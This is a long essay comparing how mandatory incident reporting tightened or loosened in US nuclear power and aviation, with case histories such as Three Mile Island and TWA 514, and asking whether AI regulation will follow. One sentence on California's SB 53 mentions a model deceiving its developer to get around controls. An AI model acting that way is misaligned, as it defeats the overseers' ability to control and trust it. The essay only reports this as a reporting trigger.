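# How mandatory incident reporting tightened in nuclear power, aviation and medicine, and whether AI will follow

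## What a reporting regime is and how to tell whether it has tightened

Incident reporting means telling an outside body that a technology has failed or nearly failed. Many countries require nuclear plants, airlines, and makers of drugs and medical devices to report certain failures. An incident reporting regime is the set of rules that govern which events someone must or may report, to whom, how fast, and what happens after a report. Lawmakers have begun to write such rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and people who argue for them usually point to these older industries.

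One of their arguments is historical. Strad, a recent graduate working in tech, writes in *The Need for an Effective AI Incident Reporting Framework*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that reporting standards "often become more solidified as the technology's ability to cause disruptions in society increases". Strad adds that AI seems to be on that path, but makes the whole argument in two sentences near the end and gives no evidence for it. Writers on AI policy often assume something similar and seldom test it.

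It is also vague. "Solidified" could mean that the rules get stricter, or only that everyone uses the same form, and most of the post is about standard forms. Testing it requires defined terms, a way to measure strictness, and a decision about what "ability to cause disruptions" covers.

### Who reports, and who learns their name

Mandatory reporting is required by law, with a penalty for failing to report. In voluntary reporting, an authority invites reports without requiring them, often in exchange for protection. This is usually a safe harbour, a promise that nobody will use a timely, good-faith report to punish the person who made it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, adds a third kind, citizen reporting, in which reports come from the public, journalists and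 watchdog groups. CSET thought each kind inadequate alone. Voluntary reporting in healthcare, for instance, had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

Reporting regimes also differ in who learns the reporter's identity. Wei and Heim's review of nine US industries, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), distinguishes three arrangements. In an open system, everyone who sees the report knows who sent it. In a confidential system, the receiving body knows but does not pass the name on. In an anonymous system, only the reporter knows, which protects the reporter well but makes it hard for an investigator to ask follow-up questions.

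The labels "confidential" and "anonymous" are not always used consistently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, as confidential, while Wei and Heim say it guarantees anonymity. Both descriptions have some basis, since the system strips identifying details from the reports it receives.

Wei and Heim describe any reporting system along seven dimensions:

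- its policy goal, either learning from failures or holding someone accountable for them
- who submits and who receives reports
- the type of incident (safety, rights or security)
- how close the event came to causing harm
- whether reporting is mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with the report

They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because fines imposed for accountability discourage people from filing the reports that learning depends on. So a stricter regime doesn't necessarily produce more information.

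### From hazard to harm

Suppose a relief valve on a pressurised water system has a design flaw that sometimes makes it stick open after releasing excess pressure. That flaw is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, even while the valve sits in a warehouse. (Wei and Heim use the term "situation" once the valve is on a running plant, but many writers skip the distinction.) If the valve sticks and water drains away, but an operator notices in time and shuts a second valve behind it, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the operator notices too late and escaping steam scalds a worker, that is a harm event, in which people, property, the environment or rights suffer harm.

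A precursor is an event that contains part of the chain of failures leading to a serious accident. For a reactor, the whole chain might be that a valve sticks, the control panel wrongly shows it shut, the operators turn off the emergency cooling, and the core melts. An event with only the first two failures is a precursor. "Near miss" describes how an event ended, so it would overstate the danger if the reactor was running at very low power, and it would not fit if the steam scalded somebody. Both events would still be precursors because of what they could have led to.

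Few sources distinguish these terms so clearly. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes the incidents in aviation databases as "precursors or near-misses", as if the two were interchangeable. Strad's example of a hazard is a self-driving car that habitually speeds, but speeding is already conduct on the road rather than a latent flaw.

The distinctions matter because the categories differ greatly in size. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and a separate estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm events. A rule that covers near misses could therefore bring a regulator a hundred times as many reports as one that covers only injuries. Near-miss reporting is sometimes mandatory. British workplace regulations of 1995, for example, required employers to report "dangerous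 occurrences", such as the bursting of a closed vessel, even when nobody was injured.

### Six measures of strictness

A reporting regime has clearly tightened if it demands more than before on at least one of the following measures and no less on any other. The examples again use the valve.

| Measure | A looser rule | A tighter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The plant's operator | The operator, the valve's maker and the repair contractor |
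| Reporting threshold (the condition an event must meet before the duty applies) | A stuck valve that injures someone | Any stuck valve |
| Deadline | 30 days | 24 hours |
| Penalty for not reporting | A warning letter | A fine or the loss of a licence |
| Who investigates | The operator | An outside body that can demand records |
| What is published | Yearly totals | Every report, with the plant's name |

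Most of these overlap with Wei and Heim's seven dimensions, which do not include the deadline. But those dimensions describe how a regime is designed, and not all of them run from loose to strict.

The threshold is the easiest measure to misread because so much depends on its wording. Wei and Heim give the example of US state laws that required companies to disclose data breaches but exempted encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even about breaches in which thieves also took the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Carmakers exploited vagueness more directly. When the US road safety regulator asked for documents on safety defects, manufacturers denied that the problems were safety-related, and one of them later recalled cars for the same problem the regulator had identified.

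Investigation is also hard to judge because an independent investigator may have no power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, has no regulatory authority, and Wei and Heim think this is partly why companies cooperate with it. Moving investigations from a regulator to such a board makes them both more independent and less threatening.

A rule change often tightens reporting in one respect and loosens it in another. Suppose a state requires operators to report every stuck valve within 30 days, then changes the rule to require reports within 24 hours, but only when a valve has injured someone. A plant with 40 stuck valves a year, one of which causes an injury, would now file one report faster instead of filing 40, so people could truthfully call the change either a crackdown or deregulation.

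Real laws also differ in this way. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act gives companies ten days to report a death but covers only harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 normally gives 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it covers one kind of event before any harm occurs, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. There is no agreed formula for combining the six measures, so anyone who says a regime tightened has to say which measures tightened.

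Counting reports does not solve the problem. The number of reports roughly equals the number of events, times the share that meet the threshold, times the share of those that somebody files. Of these, the rule sets only the threshold. If a plant has 40 stuck valves and its staff report half of them, the regulator receives 20 reports. If the staff come to trust the system and report 36, the count nearly doubles even though no rule has changed. The US workplace safety regulator has similarly told employers that when a company starts taking hazards seriously, its reported injury rate may rise for a while because workers notice and report more.

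A large or rising number of reports doesn't show that reporting rules have tightened. NASA's system has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s, and reporting to it is voluntary. AI incidents rose tenfold between 2010 and 2023, according to Strad's post, but tighter law is very unlikely to be the cause, since CSET's survey found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents, both relying on citizen reports. Incident counts are also hard to interpret because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many.

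### What "capacity for disruption" covers

Capacity for disruption means how much harm a technology could do. It depends on how bad the worst plausible event would be and how widely the technology is used, and people who make the historical claim do not always mean the same one.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, classes nuclear power, aviation, dangerous biological research and the development of the most capable AI models as "security-critical" because the worst case in each is at least thousands of deaths in a short time. For reactors, the paper cites a 1975 report for the US nuclear regulator, which gave an upper bound of 3,000 early deaths and up to 60,000 later deaths from cancer. For aviation, it cites the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, with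 around 3,000 casualties. Aviation therefore reaches the thousands only through a deliberate attack, while airline accident reporting exists mainly for unintentional events. Ortega judged in March 2025 that public AI systems probably did not yet pose threats of this size but soon would if the trend continued. The proposed regime "ratchets upwards" as dangerous capabilities appear, so it would build in the tightening that the historical claim describes.

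Strad's post relies mostly on scale. The more AI spreads through society, it argues, the more incidents there will be.

Scale of use and the worst case can change independently. Airlines carry far more people now than in 1977, yet no accident since has killed as many as Tenerife did, because the number of seats on the aircraft involved roughly limits the death toll. The harm from a medicine depends almost entirely on scale of use, since a dose can harm only one patient and a bad drug becomes a public disaster when many people take it. In a country that stops building reactors, the scale of nuclear power stays flat, but a new study can still raise or lower the estimated worst case without any change to a plant. This makes causes harder to identify, because regulators act on estimates of the worst case and an accident can change those estimates.

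### Three claims in one

Strad's sentence contains three claims that each need their own evidence: that the rules tightened, that growing capacity for disruption caused the tightening, and that AI resembles the older cases in the ways that matter.

The common view is that reporting rules have tightened, which can be checked against the record. CSET found that the US government had shifted from voluntary cybersecurity standards to mandates in selected areas, but its findings on healthcare fit this pattern less well. *The Government of Risk* (2001), a comparison of nine British cases by Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, starts from the observation that states regulate some risks aggressively and others only modestly, so there is little reason to expect regulation to move in the same direction everywhere. Other kinds of rules can also be mistaken for evidence about reporting. *Where risk society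 meets the regulatory state*, a related study, divides regulation into "director", "detector" and "effector" activities, roughly setting the aims, gathering information and changing behaviour. Reporting is a detector activity, so a new licensing requirement for drugs or aircraft shows that regulation as a whole tightened but is not evidence that reporting rules did.

Strad's post implies that reporting rules tighten because of an industry's capacity for disruption, but there are two other possible explanations. One is that particular disasters caused the tightening. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that many industries got rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. The other is politics. *Explaining risk regulation regimes* tested four cases against the hypothesis that the state does the minimum needed to correct failures of markets and tort law. Only the regulation of dogs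 fitted the hypothesis, and it fitted imperfectly. The other cases had more or less regulation than expected, and the study considered public opinion and well-organised interest groups as explanations. This evidence is indirect, since a market failure is not the same as a capacity for disruption, but it counts against any simple rule that regulation follows need.

Writers disagree most openly about how closely these industries resemble AI. Ortega treats similar worst cases as a reason for similar rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds the work on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" that proven frameworks would carry over. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the comparison with aviation and clinical research imperfect, because AI capabilities change quickly and people disagree about what to measure. *Beyond Training* (2026)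 finds no older sector that exactly matches the oversight of AI models in use. Wei and Heim favour learning from other industries but are unsure that aviation's voluntary system suits AI, where competing developers have been reluctant to share information and harms are likely to occur in many industries.

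## Nuclear power

The United States has a long record to examine because it has licensed civilian reactors since the 1950s and rewritten its reporting rules many times. The rules grew stricter until the early 1980s. Since then the two main rules have mostly loosened, and in September 2026 the regulator proposed changing them again.

### The rules before 1979

The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, first required incident notices in the late 1950s, as part of its radiation protection rules (10 CFR Part 20). A licensee had to notify the agency immediately if an incident might have given someone a dose of 25 rem or more, and within 24 hours if the dose might have reached 5 rem, which is today's annual limit for an American radiation worker. Large releases, long shutdowns and expensive damage also triggered a notice. These triggers all depended on consequences,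 so a valve that stuck open for a few minutes and hurt nobody usually would not have required a notice.

The agency learned of smaller failures through the technical specifications it attached to each plant's operating licence. These required the operator to report equipment faults and breaches of operating limits even when no harm followed. Under the standard guidance of the mid-1970s, operators reported the more serious events by telephone within 24 hours and in writing within two weeks, and the rest in writing within 30 days. These requirements lowered the reporting threshold a great deal, but they were written into individual licences and their wording varied from plant to plant.

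Congress added two more duties in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the old agency and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One required the NRC to report to Congress every quarter on "abnormal occurrences", meaning events the NRC judged significant for public health or safety. This duty tightened only the publication of incidents, because it applied to the NRC and not to the plants. Congress cut the reports to one a year in 1995.

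The other, much broader duty took effect in 1977 as Part 21 of the NRC's rules. It requires firms that build, run or supply nuclear plants to report any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. Directors and responsible officers who knowingly fail to do so face a civil penalty. Part 21 therefore tightened reporting in three ways, by bringing in suppliers, making individuals liable to punishment, and covering hazards as well as events.

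By late 1977, the NRC was receiving a steady flow of reports. One was about an event that followed most of the same course as the Three Mile Island accident 18 months later.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The sticking relief valve in the earlier examples comes from real events at two reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at about 9% power when its supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor, was disrupted. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam but then failed to close.

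The relief valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure by holding a cushion of steam above the cooling water. With the valve open, pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. This confused the operators, because the gauge showed the tank filling while the system as a whole was losing water. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes, they realised that the relief valve was open and closed a second valve behind it. Nobody was hurt and the core survived.

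President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, later traced how this knowledge was handled. Toledo Edison, which ran the plant, had reported the event to the NRC. Babcock & Wilcox had sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate, and in November 1977 he wrote a memo proposing that the company tell its customers when to leave the emergency pumps running. In February 1978 a more senior colleague, Bert Dunn, also pressed for this guidance, warning that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Other staff at the company worried that leaving the pumps on might cause other problems. The question passed between departments, and operators received no new instructions for the next 13 months.

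The NRC was no better at acting on warnings from its own staff. In January 1978 one of its branches circulated a memo noting that the pressuriser gauge could mislead operators into stopping the pumps, but the agency did not send the warning to plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had pursued safety concerns about Davis-Besse for months, finally took them to two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979.

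Six days later the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with the reactor at 97% power. The relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They saw the pressuriser filling and cut back the emergency pumps. This time more than two hours passed before anyone shut the valve behind the stuck one, and by then much of the core was badly damaged. The Kemeny commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

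Davis-Besse was a precursor in the strict sense, and the operator reported it. The commission found that the NRC collected an enormous amount of information about operating experience but had no systematic way to check it for signs of danger. Stricter rules on any of the six measures would not obviously have helped, because none of them covers what the recipient does with a report. Wei and Heim include the recipient's use of reports among their seven dimensions, and it probably mattered more than the others at Three Mile Island.

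Reporting was also too slow. About three hours into the accident, the plant telephoned the NRC's regional office and reached an answering service because the office had not yet opened.

### The one-hour call and the written report

The United States tightened reporting deadlines and penalties most sharply in 1980. In February the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.72, which required every operating plant to telephone the agency within one hour of a significant event. Direct lines connected the plants to an operations centre staffed day and night. Congress also raised the maximum civil penalty for breaking NRC rules that year, from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation.

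The NRC revised the rule in 1983 and added 10 CFR 50.73, which replaced the written reports required by individual licences with a single licensee event report. The NRC uses the telephone call required by the first rule to decide whether to act. In the written report, the operator explains what happened and why, what the consequences were or could have been, and what it will do to prevent a repeat.

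The rules for telephone and written reports both cover an unplanned shutdown by the reactor's protection system, serious damage to a safety barrier, and any event that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job. A plant that declares an emergency must call immediately. The written rule also covers slower problems, such as a single fault that disables several supposedly independent pieces of equipment. Most of these events must be reported even if they cause no harm, so the rules cover near misses and precursors.

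| Rules in force | First notice | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions, mid-1970s | 24 hours for the more serious events | Two weeks for those, 30 days for others |
| From 1980 | One hour for significant events | As before |
| From January 1984 | One hour or four hours | 30 days |
| From January 2001 | One, four or eight hours | 60 days |

The 1983 changes loosened some requirements and tightened others. The NRC extended the deadline for phoning in many nonemergency events from one hour to four. According to the preamble to its *Licensee Event Report System* (1983), plants would stop submitting written reports on "less significant events" but would describe the rest in more technical detail, so that engineers could study trends and spot accident precursors. The agency aimed not to increase the industry's total effort.

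The industry doubted that it would succeed. Of the 47 letters that the NRC received, five predicted a great expansion of work, and one estimate was that the effort would triple, although two letters expected far fewer reports. The NRC had considered a 15-day deadline, but many operators objected and it chose 30 days. One operator estimated that anything shorter would take about 40 person-years of labour a year across the industry. The NRC also narrowed a proposed duty to report every evacuation of a room after a radioactive release, because small spills caused such evacuations fairly often. The final version covered only releases that seriously hampered safety work, such as one that forced staff to leave the control room.

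The NRC refused to drop the requirement to report reactor shutdowns. The industry's institute had counted an average of 55 a month, or 660 extra reports a year, and estimated that each report would take 100 hours to prepare. The NRC replied that plants already had to investigate these events internally, and that frequent need for the safety systems was itself a warning sign. The rule therefore lowered the reporting threshold for one important class of events, although the NRC expected it to add nothing to the total reporting burden.

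### What the industry kept for itself

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the Kemeny commission had called for the industry to set and police its own standards. INPO inspects its members' plants, collects their operating experience and circulates the lessons. It shares its findings with members but mostly keeps them from the public.

Voluntary data collection through INPO also twice took the place of mandatory reporting that the NRC had planned. In January 1980 the NRC announced a plan to require utilities to contribute to a database of equipment failures. Contributing had been voluntary, and many utilities neglected it. The 44 letters in response generally opposed the plan. At the end of that year the agency approved a single compulsory system for both event reports and reliability data. Then in June 1981 INPO offered to run and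 fund the database and to check, during its visits to plants, whether utilities were contributing. The NRC dropped the compulsory system, said it was "relaxing the reporting requirements", and warned that it might write new rules if the voluntary arrangement failed. It proposed mandatory data reporting again in 1996 but dropped the proposal the following year, after the industry offered to supply the data voluntarily through INPO.

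Within three years of Three Mile Island, the regulator had demanded faster reports of significant events but left routine failure data to a private body. Outsiders can read the event reports but generally not the failure data. Whether keeping data confidential yields better information is discussed in the comparison of compulsory and confidential systems.

### After Chernobyl

Until 1986 no general treaty required a country to tell its neighbours about a reactor accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published guidelines in 1985, but they were voluntary. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

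Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and it took effect in October 1986. Member states must notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident and the information needed to limit the harm. The duty applies when a radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state.

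This made reporting mandatory where it had been voluntary, but the requirement is loose by domestic standards. It sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report. The threshold for reporting is also high. Davis-Besse would not have met it, and Three Mile Island probably would not have either, because it released little radioactivity.

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to give countries a common way to explain nuclear events to the public. Countries rate their own events from 1 to 7, with each step representing a roughly tenfold increase in severity. Three Mile Island is rated 5 and Chernobyl 7. The scale does not create a legal duty to report events.

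### The 2000 amendments

The next big revision in the United States loosened the requirements. In October 2000 the NRC amended both event rules to cut reporting on "events of little or no safety significance" and to match deadlines to when it needed the information. The deadline for many nonemergency calls moved from four hours to eight, and the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60. The agency kept the four-hour deadline for events that might need a fairly prompt reaction, such as an unplanned shutdown, or that might alarm the public. The eight-hour deadline applied to events that might require the agency to act within about a day, for instance by sending inspectors.

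The NRC has both raised and lowered the threshold for reporting. The old rules required a report whenever a plant was in a condition outside its design basis, the set of conditions its designers had planned for. The NRC dropped this requirement and proposed a replacement covering badly degraded components whose faults might recur elsewhere in the plant. Operators objected that they would have to screen every component failure. The NRC then narrowed the replacement to single causes that could have disabled safety equipment in two or more different systems, and expected fewer reports than under the old requirement.

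Operators also objected to a fixed list of safety systems whose activation they must report. They preferred to go by each plant's own safety documents, but the NRC pointed out that these differed between plants. Some older plants did not classify the backup feedwater system as a safety feature, although it did the same job as at newer plants. Under the fixed list, some operators would report more than before, but the industry as a whole would report less.

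The consultation drew 27 letters: 24 from plant operators, two from utility organisations and one from a state agency. There were also public meetings, but no public-interest group sent a letter. The NRC's reasons could still be good, because a 60-day report can contain a finished analysis of causes where a 30-day report might contain a guess. The agency still made this argument two decades later. But the deadlines clearly loosened, and the threshold loosened on balance.

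In 2015, however, the NRC added a requirement to report cyberattacks on plants, with deadlines of one, four or eight hours.

### A winter storm at Pilgrim

In January 2015, for example, a winter storm cut off the outside electricity supply to the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, and the reactor shut down automatically. Nobody declared an emergency, but the amended 50.72 requires operators to report an unplanned shutdown from power within four hours, so the operator had to phone the NRC's operations centre. The officer on duty there records each call, enters the event in a database and alerts managers by telephone if it looks complicated, usually within an hour.

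About ten hours after the first notice, the operator sent a second because the plant's recovery was not going smoothly and some systems meant to limit the consequences had failed. The NRC then moved its incident response centre into monitoring mode, even though the plant still had not met the criteria for an emergency. Under 50.73, the operator also had 60 days, until late March, to submit a written report explaining the causes of the shutdown and setting out the corrections.

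The NRC would have learned little from the first call alone, except that there had been a storm and a shutdown. The second call changed how the agency responded that day, and the written report would have come far too late to affect that response.

### The petition to end nonemergency calls

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to abolish immediate notices for all nonemergency events. The institute argued that the notices duplicated what plants already told resident inspectors, the NRC staff who work at each site, and that they distracted engineers who should be dealing with the event. It also argued that the public could wait for the written reports, and claimed that in almost 40 years the NRC had never needed to act within the four or eight hours allowed for a notice.

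The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) cites Pilgrim, among other examples, in response to that last claim. It also cites Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, where both reactors tripped in April 2015 and the agency decided on a special inspection within about a day. The NRC carried out 140 such reactive inspections between 2006 and 2018, although the yearly number fell from an average of about 14 in the first seven years to four in 2018.

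The agency also rejected the idea that inspectors could replace the calls. No rule required plants to tell the inspectors anything, and an inspector might not hear until Monday about a shutdown on Friday night. If inspectors had to pass the news to headquarters, the work would move from the company to the regulator.

The complaint about burden was better supported. One commenter estimated that each operator carried out 30 to 40 assessments a year that ended in a decision not to report. Others blamed words such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could" for long arguments over what had to be reported. The NRC accepted that some triggers took much more effort than others. By its own figures, notices about lost emergency-response capability fell from hundreds a year to between 50 and 60 after it endorsed clearer industry guidance in 2014, although the rule itself did not change.

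Of the 16 comments on the petition, the 11 from the institute and plant operators supported it, and two, from a private citizen and a nongovernmental organisation, opposed it. The NRC refused to abolish the notices altogether but agreed to review each trigger.

### From the 2024 draft to the 2026 proposals

The review produced a draft rule in June 2024. Furstenau (2024), in *Proposed Rule*, a paper that the NRC's acting executive director sent to its commissioners, recommended ending six of the nonemergency triggers:

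- a discharge of emergency cooling water into the reactor system
- the activation of certain other safety systems
- an event that could have prevented a safety function
- the transport of a contaminated person to an outside hospital
- a major loss of emergency communications or assessment equipment
- an event about which the plant plans a news release or tells another government agency

The staff argued that these events were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action, or would reach the agency through inspections and written reports anyway. They estimated a net saving of $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the life of the rule, a small sum for the NRC and an industry of more than 90 reactors to share. They conceded that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. Notices normally appear on the NRC's website by the next business day, and the events dropped from the rule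 would no longer appear there.

The draft would still have required the first Pilgrim call, because reactor shutdowns stayed on the list of reportable events. The second call seems to have been about failed safety systems. The staff wanted to drop the trigger that covers such failures, but a separate duty to report worsening conditions might still have required the call.

One member of the NRC staff formally refused to concur, partly over openness and partly because, the staff member argued, resident inspectors would end up doing the reporting that companies no longer did. The commissioners had ruled that out in 2021, and had told the staff to abandon the project if it would unacceptably weaken the agency's awareness of events. An alternative from within the staff was to keep the three triggers on safety systems with a deadline longer than eight hours, and to keep the notice about lost emergency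 equipment or at least consult the states, which have to protect people outside the plant. This seems the better answer to the complaint about burden, since it gives engineers more time without leaving the NRC to find out by other means. Only three years earlier, the NRC itself had said that it might need to act immediately when a plant lost emergency equipment.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The largest result so far is a 553-page package from July 2026, which combines 17 measures, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The package amends Part 50, which contains both event rules, but the main changes that the NRC (2026) announced concern construction, emergency planning, quality assurance, siting, licence renewal and fuel, not event reports.

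Those are in a separate proposal that the NRC announced in September. According to a trade press summary, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the proposal would "update" the requirements for reporting nonemergency events, clarify the defect reports that began with Part 21, and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping. "Update" could mean anything from deleting the six triggers to letting plants file online, which the 2024 draft would also have allowed. Some loosening is likely, because the proposal's stated aim is to remove unnecessary constraints.

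Other proposals under the same order also concern reporting. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) describes reduced reporting in some circumstances, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* lists event notifications among the security rules due for revision. None of these changes is final. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the final version of the July package and 31 March 2027 for what appears to be the September proposal.

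## Aviation

American law gave the government duties concerning air accidents before it gave airlines any. In the *Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Congress required the Secretary of Commerce to investigate civil flying accidents, record them and "make public the causes". The same section required him to foster air commerce, so his department, like the Atomic Energy Commission later, had to both promote an industry and identify its faults.

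### Publishing the causes of crashes

The department soon stopped publishing detailed accident reports, although the law had not changed. In *The "Rock"*, a history of the dispute, Johnson (2000) recounts that William MacCracken, the first head of the department's Aeronautics Branch, released such reports at first. Pilots, manufacturers and operators protested, so he switched to statistics issued twice a year. In February 1930 the Attorney General advised that the statistics substantially complied with the Act.

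There was a serious argument for secrecy. MacCracken, who had left the government by then, wrote in April 1930 that witnesses gave their opinions more freely when they knew that investigators would keep them confidential. Senator Hiram Bingham told colleagues about a fatal crash that investigators could not explain until a friend of the dead pilot admitted, in confidence, that the two had been drinking before the flight.

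But the department had shared some findings with airlines while withholding them from the families of the dead. In January 1930, after a fatal crash near Fairfax Airport, airline employees destroyed the wreckage as soon as the bodies were out. A department inspector had allowed it and explained that "we are trying to sell aviation to the public".

The policy collapsed after 31 March 1931, when an airliner crashed in Kansas and killed the football coach Knute Rockne and seven others. Within days the department blamed a broken propeller, which it thought had come off in flight. It then found the propeller buried beneath the engine and blamed ice instead.

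Three years later, *An Act To amend the Air Commerce Act of 1926* (1934) allowed investigators to hold public hearings and compel witnesses to testify. It also required the department to publish the probable cause of any accident that killed or seriously injured someone. In return, Congress barred litigants from using the findings in lawsuits over the accident. It also protected witnesses who claimed their right to silence from prosecution over what they were then forced to reveal.

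Under the amended Act, U.S. Department of Commerce regulations also required the pilot and owner to report an accident immediately if it hurt someone or damaged property or an aircraft.

### Who investigates

The department also ran the radio beacons that pilots steered by, so its investigators sometimes had to judge their own employer. After a 1935 crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting, the department faulted the airline, but a Senate committee found fault with the department itself.

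It took almost fifty years, with one clear reversal, to separate crash investigators from the people who regulate or promote flying. Congress created a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, but President Roosevelt abolished it in 1940 and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules and controlled fares. In 1958 Congress handed safety regulation to what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and left crash investigation with the Civil Aeronautics Board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over investigations in 1967, at first as part of the new Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent from 1975.

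Governments also accepted duties to each other. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted in 1951, the country where an accident happens must investigate it and promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. Later editions added serious incidents. The investigating country should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a public final report, if possible within a year. These duties are much broader than those in the nuclear convention of 1986, which covers only releases that might cross a border. Countries can still opt out of particular standards in the annex if they declare the difference.

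### What American operators must report

The main American reporting rule is Part 830 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), under which an operator must notify the NTSB "immediately" of any accident and of certain serious incidents.

An accident is an event between boarding and leaving the aircraft in which someone dies or suffers serious injury, or the aircraft suffers substantial damage. An incident is anything else that affects or could affect safety, and an operator has to notify the NTSB only if the incident is on a list. The list includes:

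- a failure of the flight controls
- a fire in flight
- a pilot too ill or injured to work
- the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays
- a landing or take-off by an airliner on a taxiway or the wrong runway
- an automatic collision warning that the crew had to obey to avert a substantial risk of collision

After an accident, the operator has ten days to file a written report. After a listed incident, it files one only if the NTSB asks. The operator must also preserve the wreckage, a rule that would have prohibited what the employees did at Fairfax.

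If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails in flight and the crew lands safely, the failure is not an accident, because the rule excludes damage confined to a single engine from "substantial damage". It is also not a listed incident unless something else goes wrong, such as a fire or debris bursting through the engine's casing. If both engines lose power for a sustained period, the operator must notify the NTSB immediately.

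The single failure would still normally be reported to the FAA under separate rules on mechanical faults. Airlines must report engine shutdowns, fires, brake failures and many other defects within 96 hours, whether or not anybody was in danger. Companies that hold the approval for an aircraft's design must report certain failures and defects within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. These rules cover precursors that Part 830 leaves out, but they mostly concern mechanical faults. Neither they nor Part 830 covers every case in which a mechanically sound aircraft nearly crashes because people misunderstood each other.

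Overall, the NTSB has tightened its reporting rule, Part 830, slowly and in steps. In 2010 it added the items on displays, runways and collision warnings, among others. Inflation also lowers the reporting threshold a little each year, because operators must report damage to other people's property above a fixed $25,000. However, the rule is more lenient on many drone crashes, and its list still has no entry for flying too close to the ground.

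### The approach to Dulles

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying to Washington National Airport. National was not accepting landings, so the crew diverted to Dulles, west of the city. At 11:04, with the aircraft at 7,000 feet and about 44 nautical miles from the airport's radio beacon, the controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude.

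The map on the approach chart showed that aircraft had to stay at or above 3,400 feet until they passed a point called Round Hill. The chart's side view of the descent left out Round Hill and gave only the final altitude of 1,800 feet. The captain said that 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer began to descend.

A few minutes later the captain noticed the 3,400-foot limit. He discussed it with the crew and decided that the clearance still allowed them to descend. According to the NTSB's 1975 accident report, he believed that if a controller guiding flights by radar cleared him for the approach without an altitude limit, he could safely descend. FAA witnesses told the inquiry that the crew was doing its own navigation, which made the pilot responsible for avoiding the ground. Another airline's pilot, cleared for the same approach earlier that morning, had asked the controller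 what altitude was safe and landed normally.

A warning horn sounded seven seconds before the aircraft hit the western slope of Mount Weather, about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board (Flight Safety Foundation, *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'*).

Six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They descended to 1,800 feet before reaching Round Hill, missed the high ground and landed. They realised their mistake only when they went over the chart afterwards. The NTSB did not name their airline, but NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies it as United.

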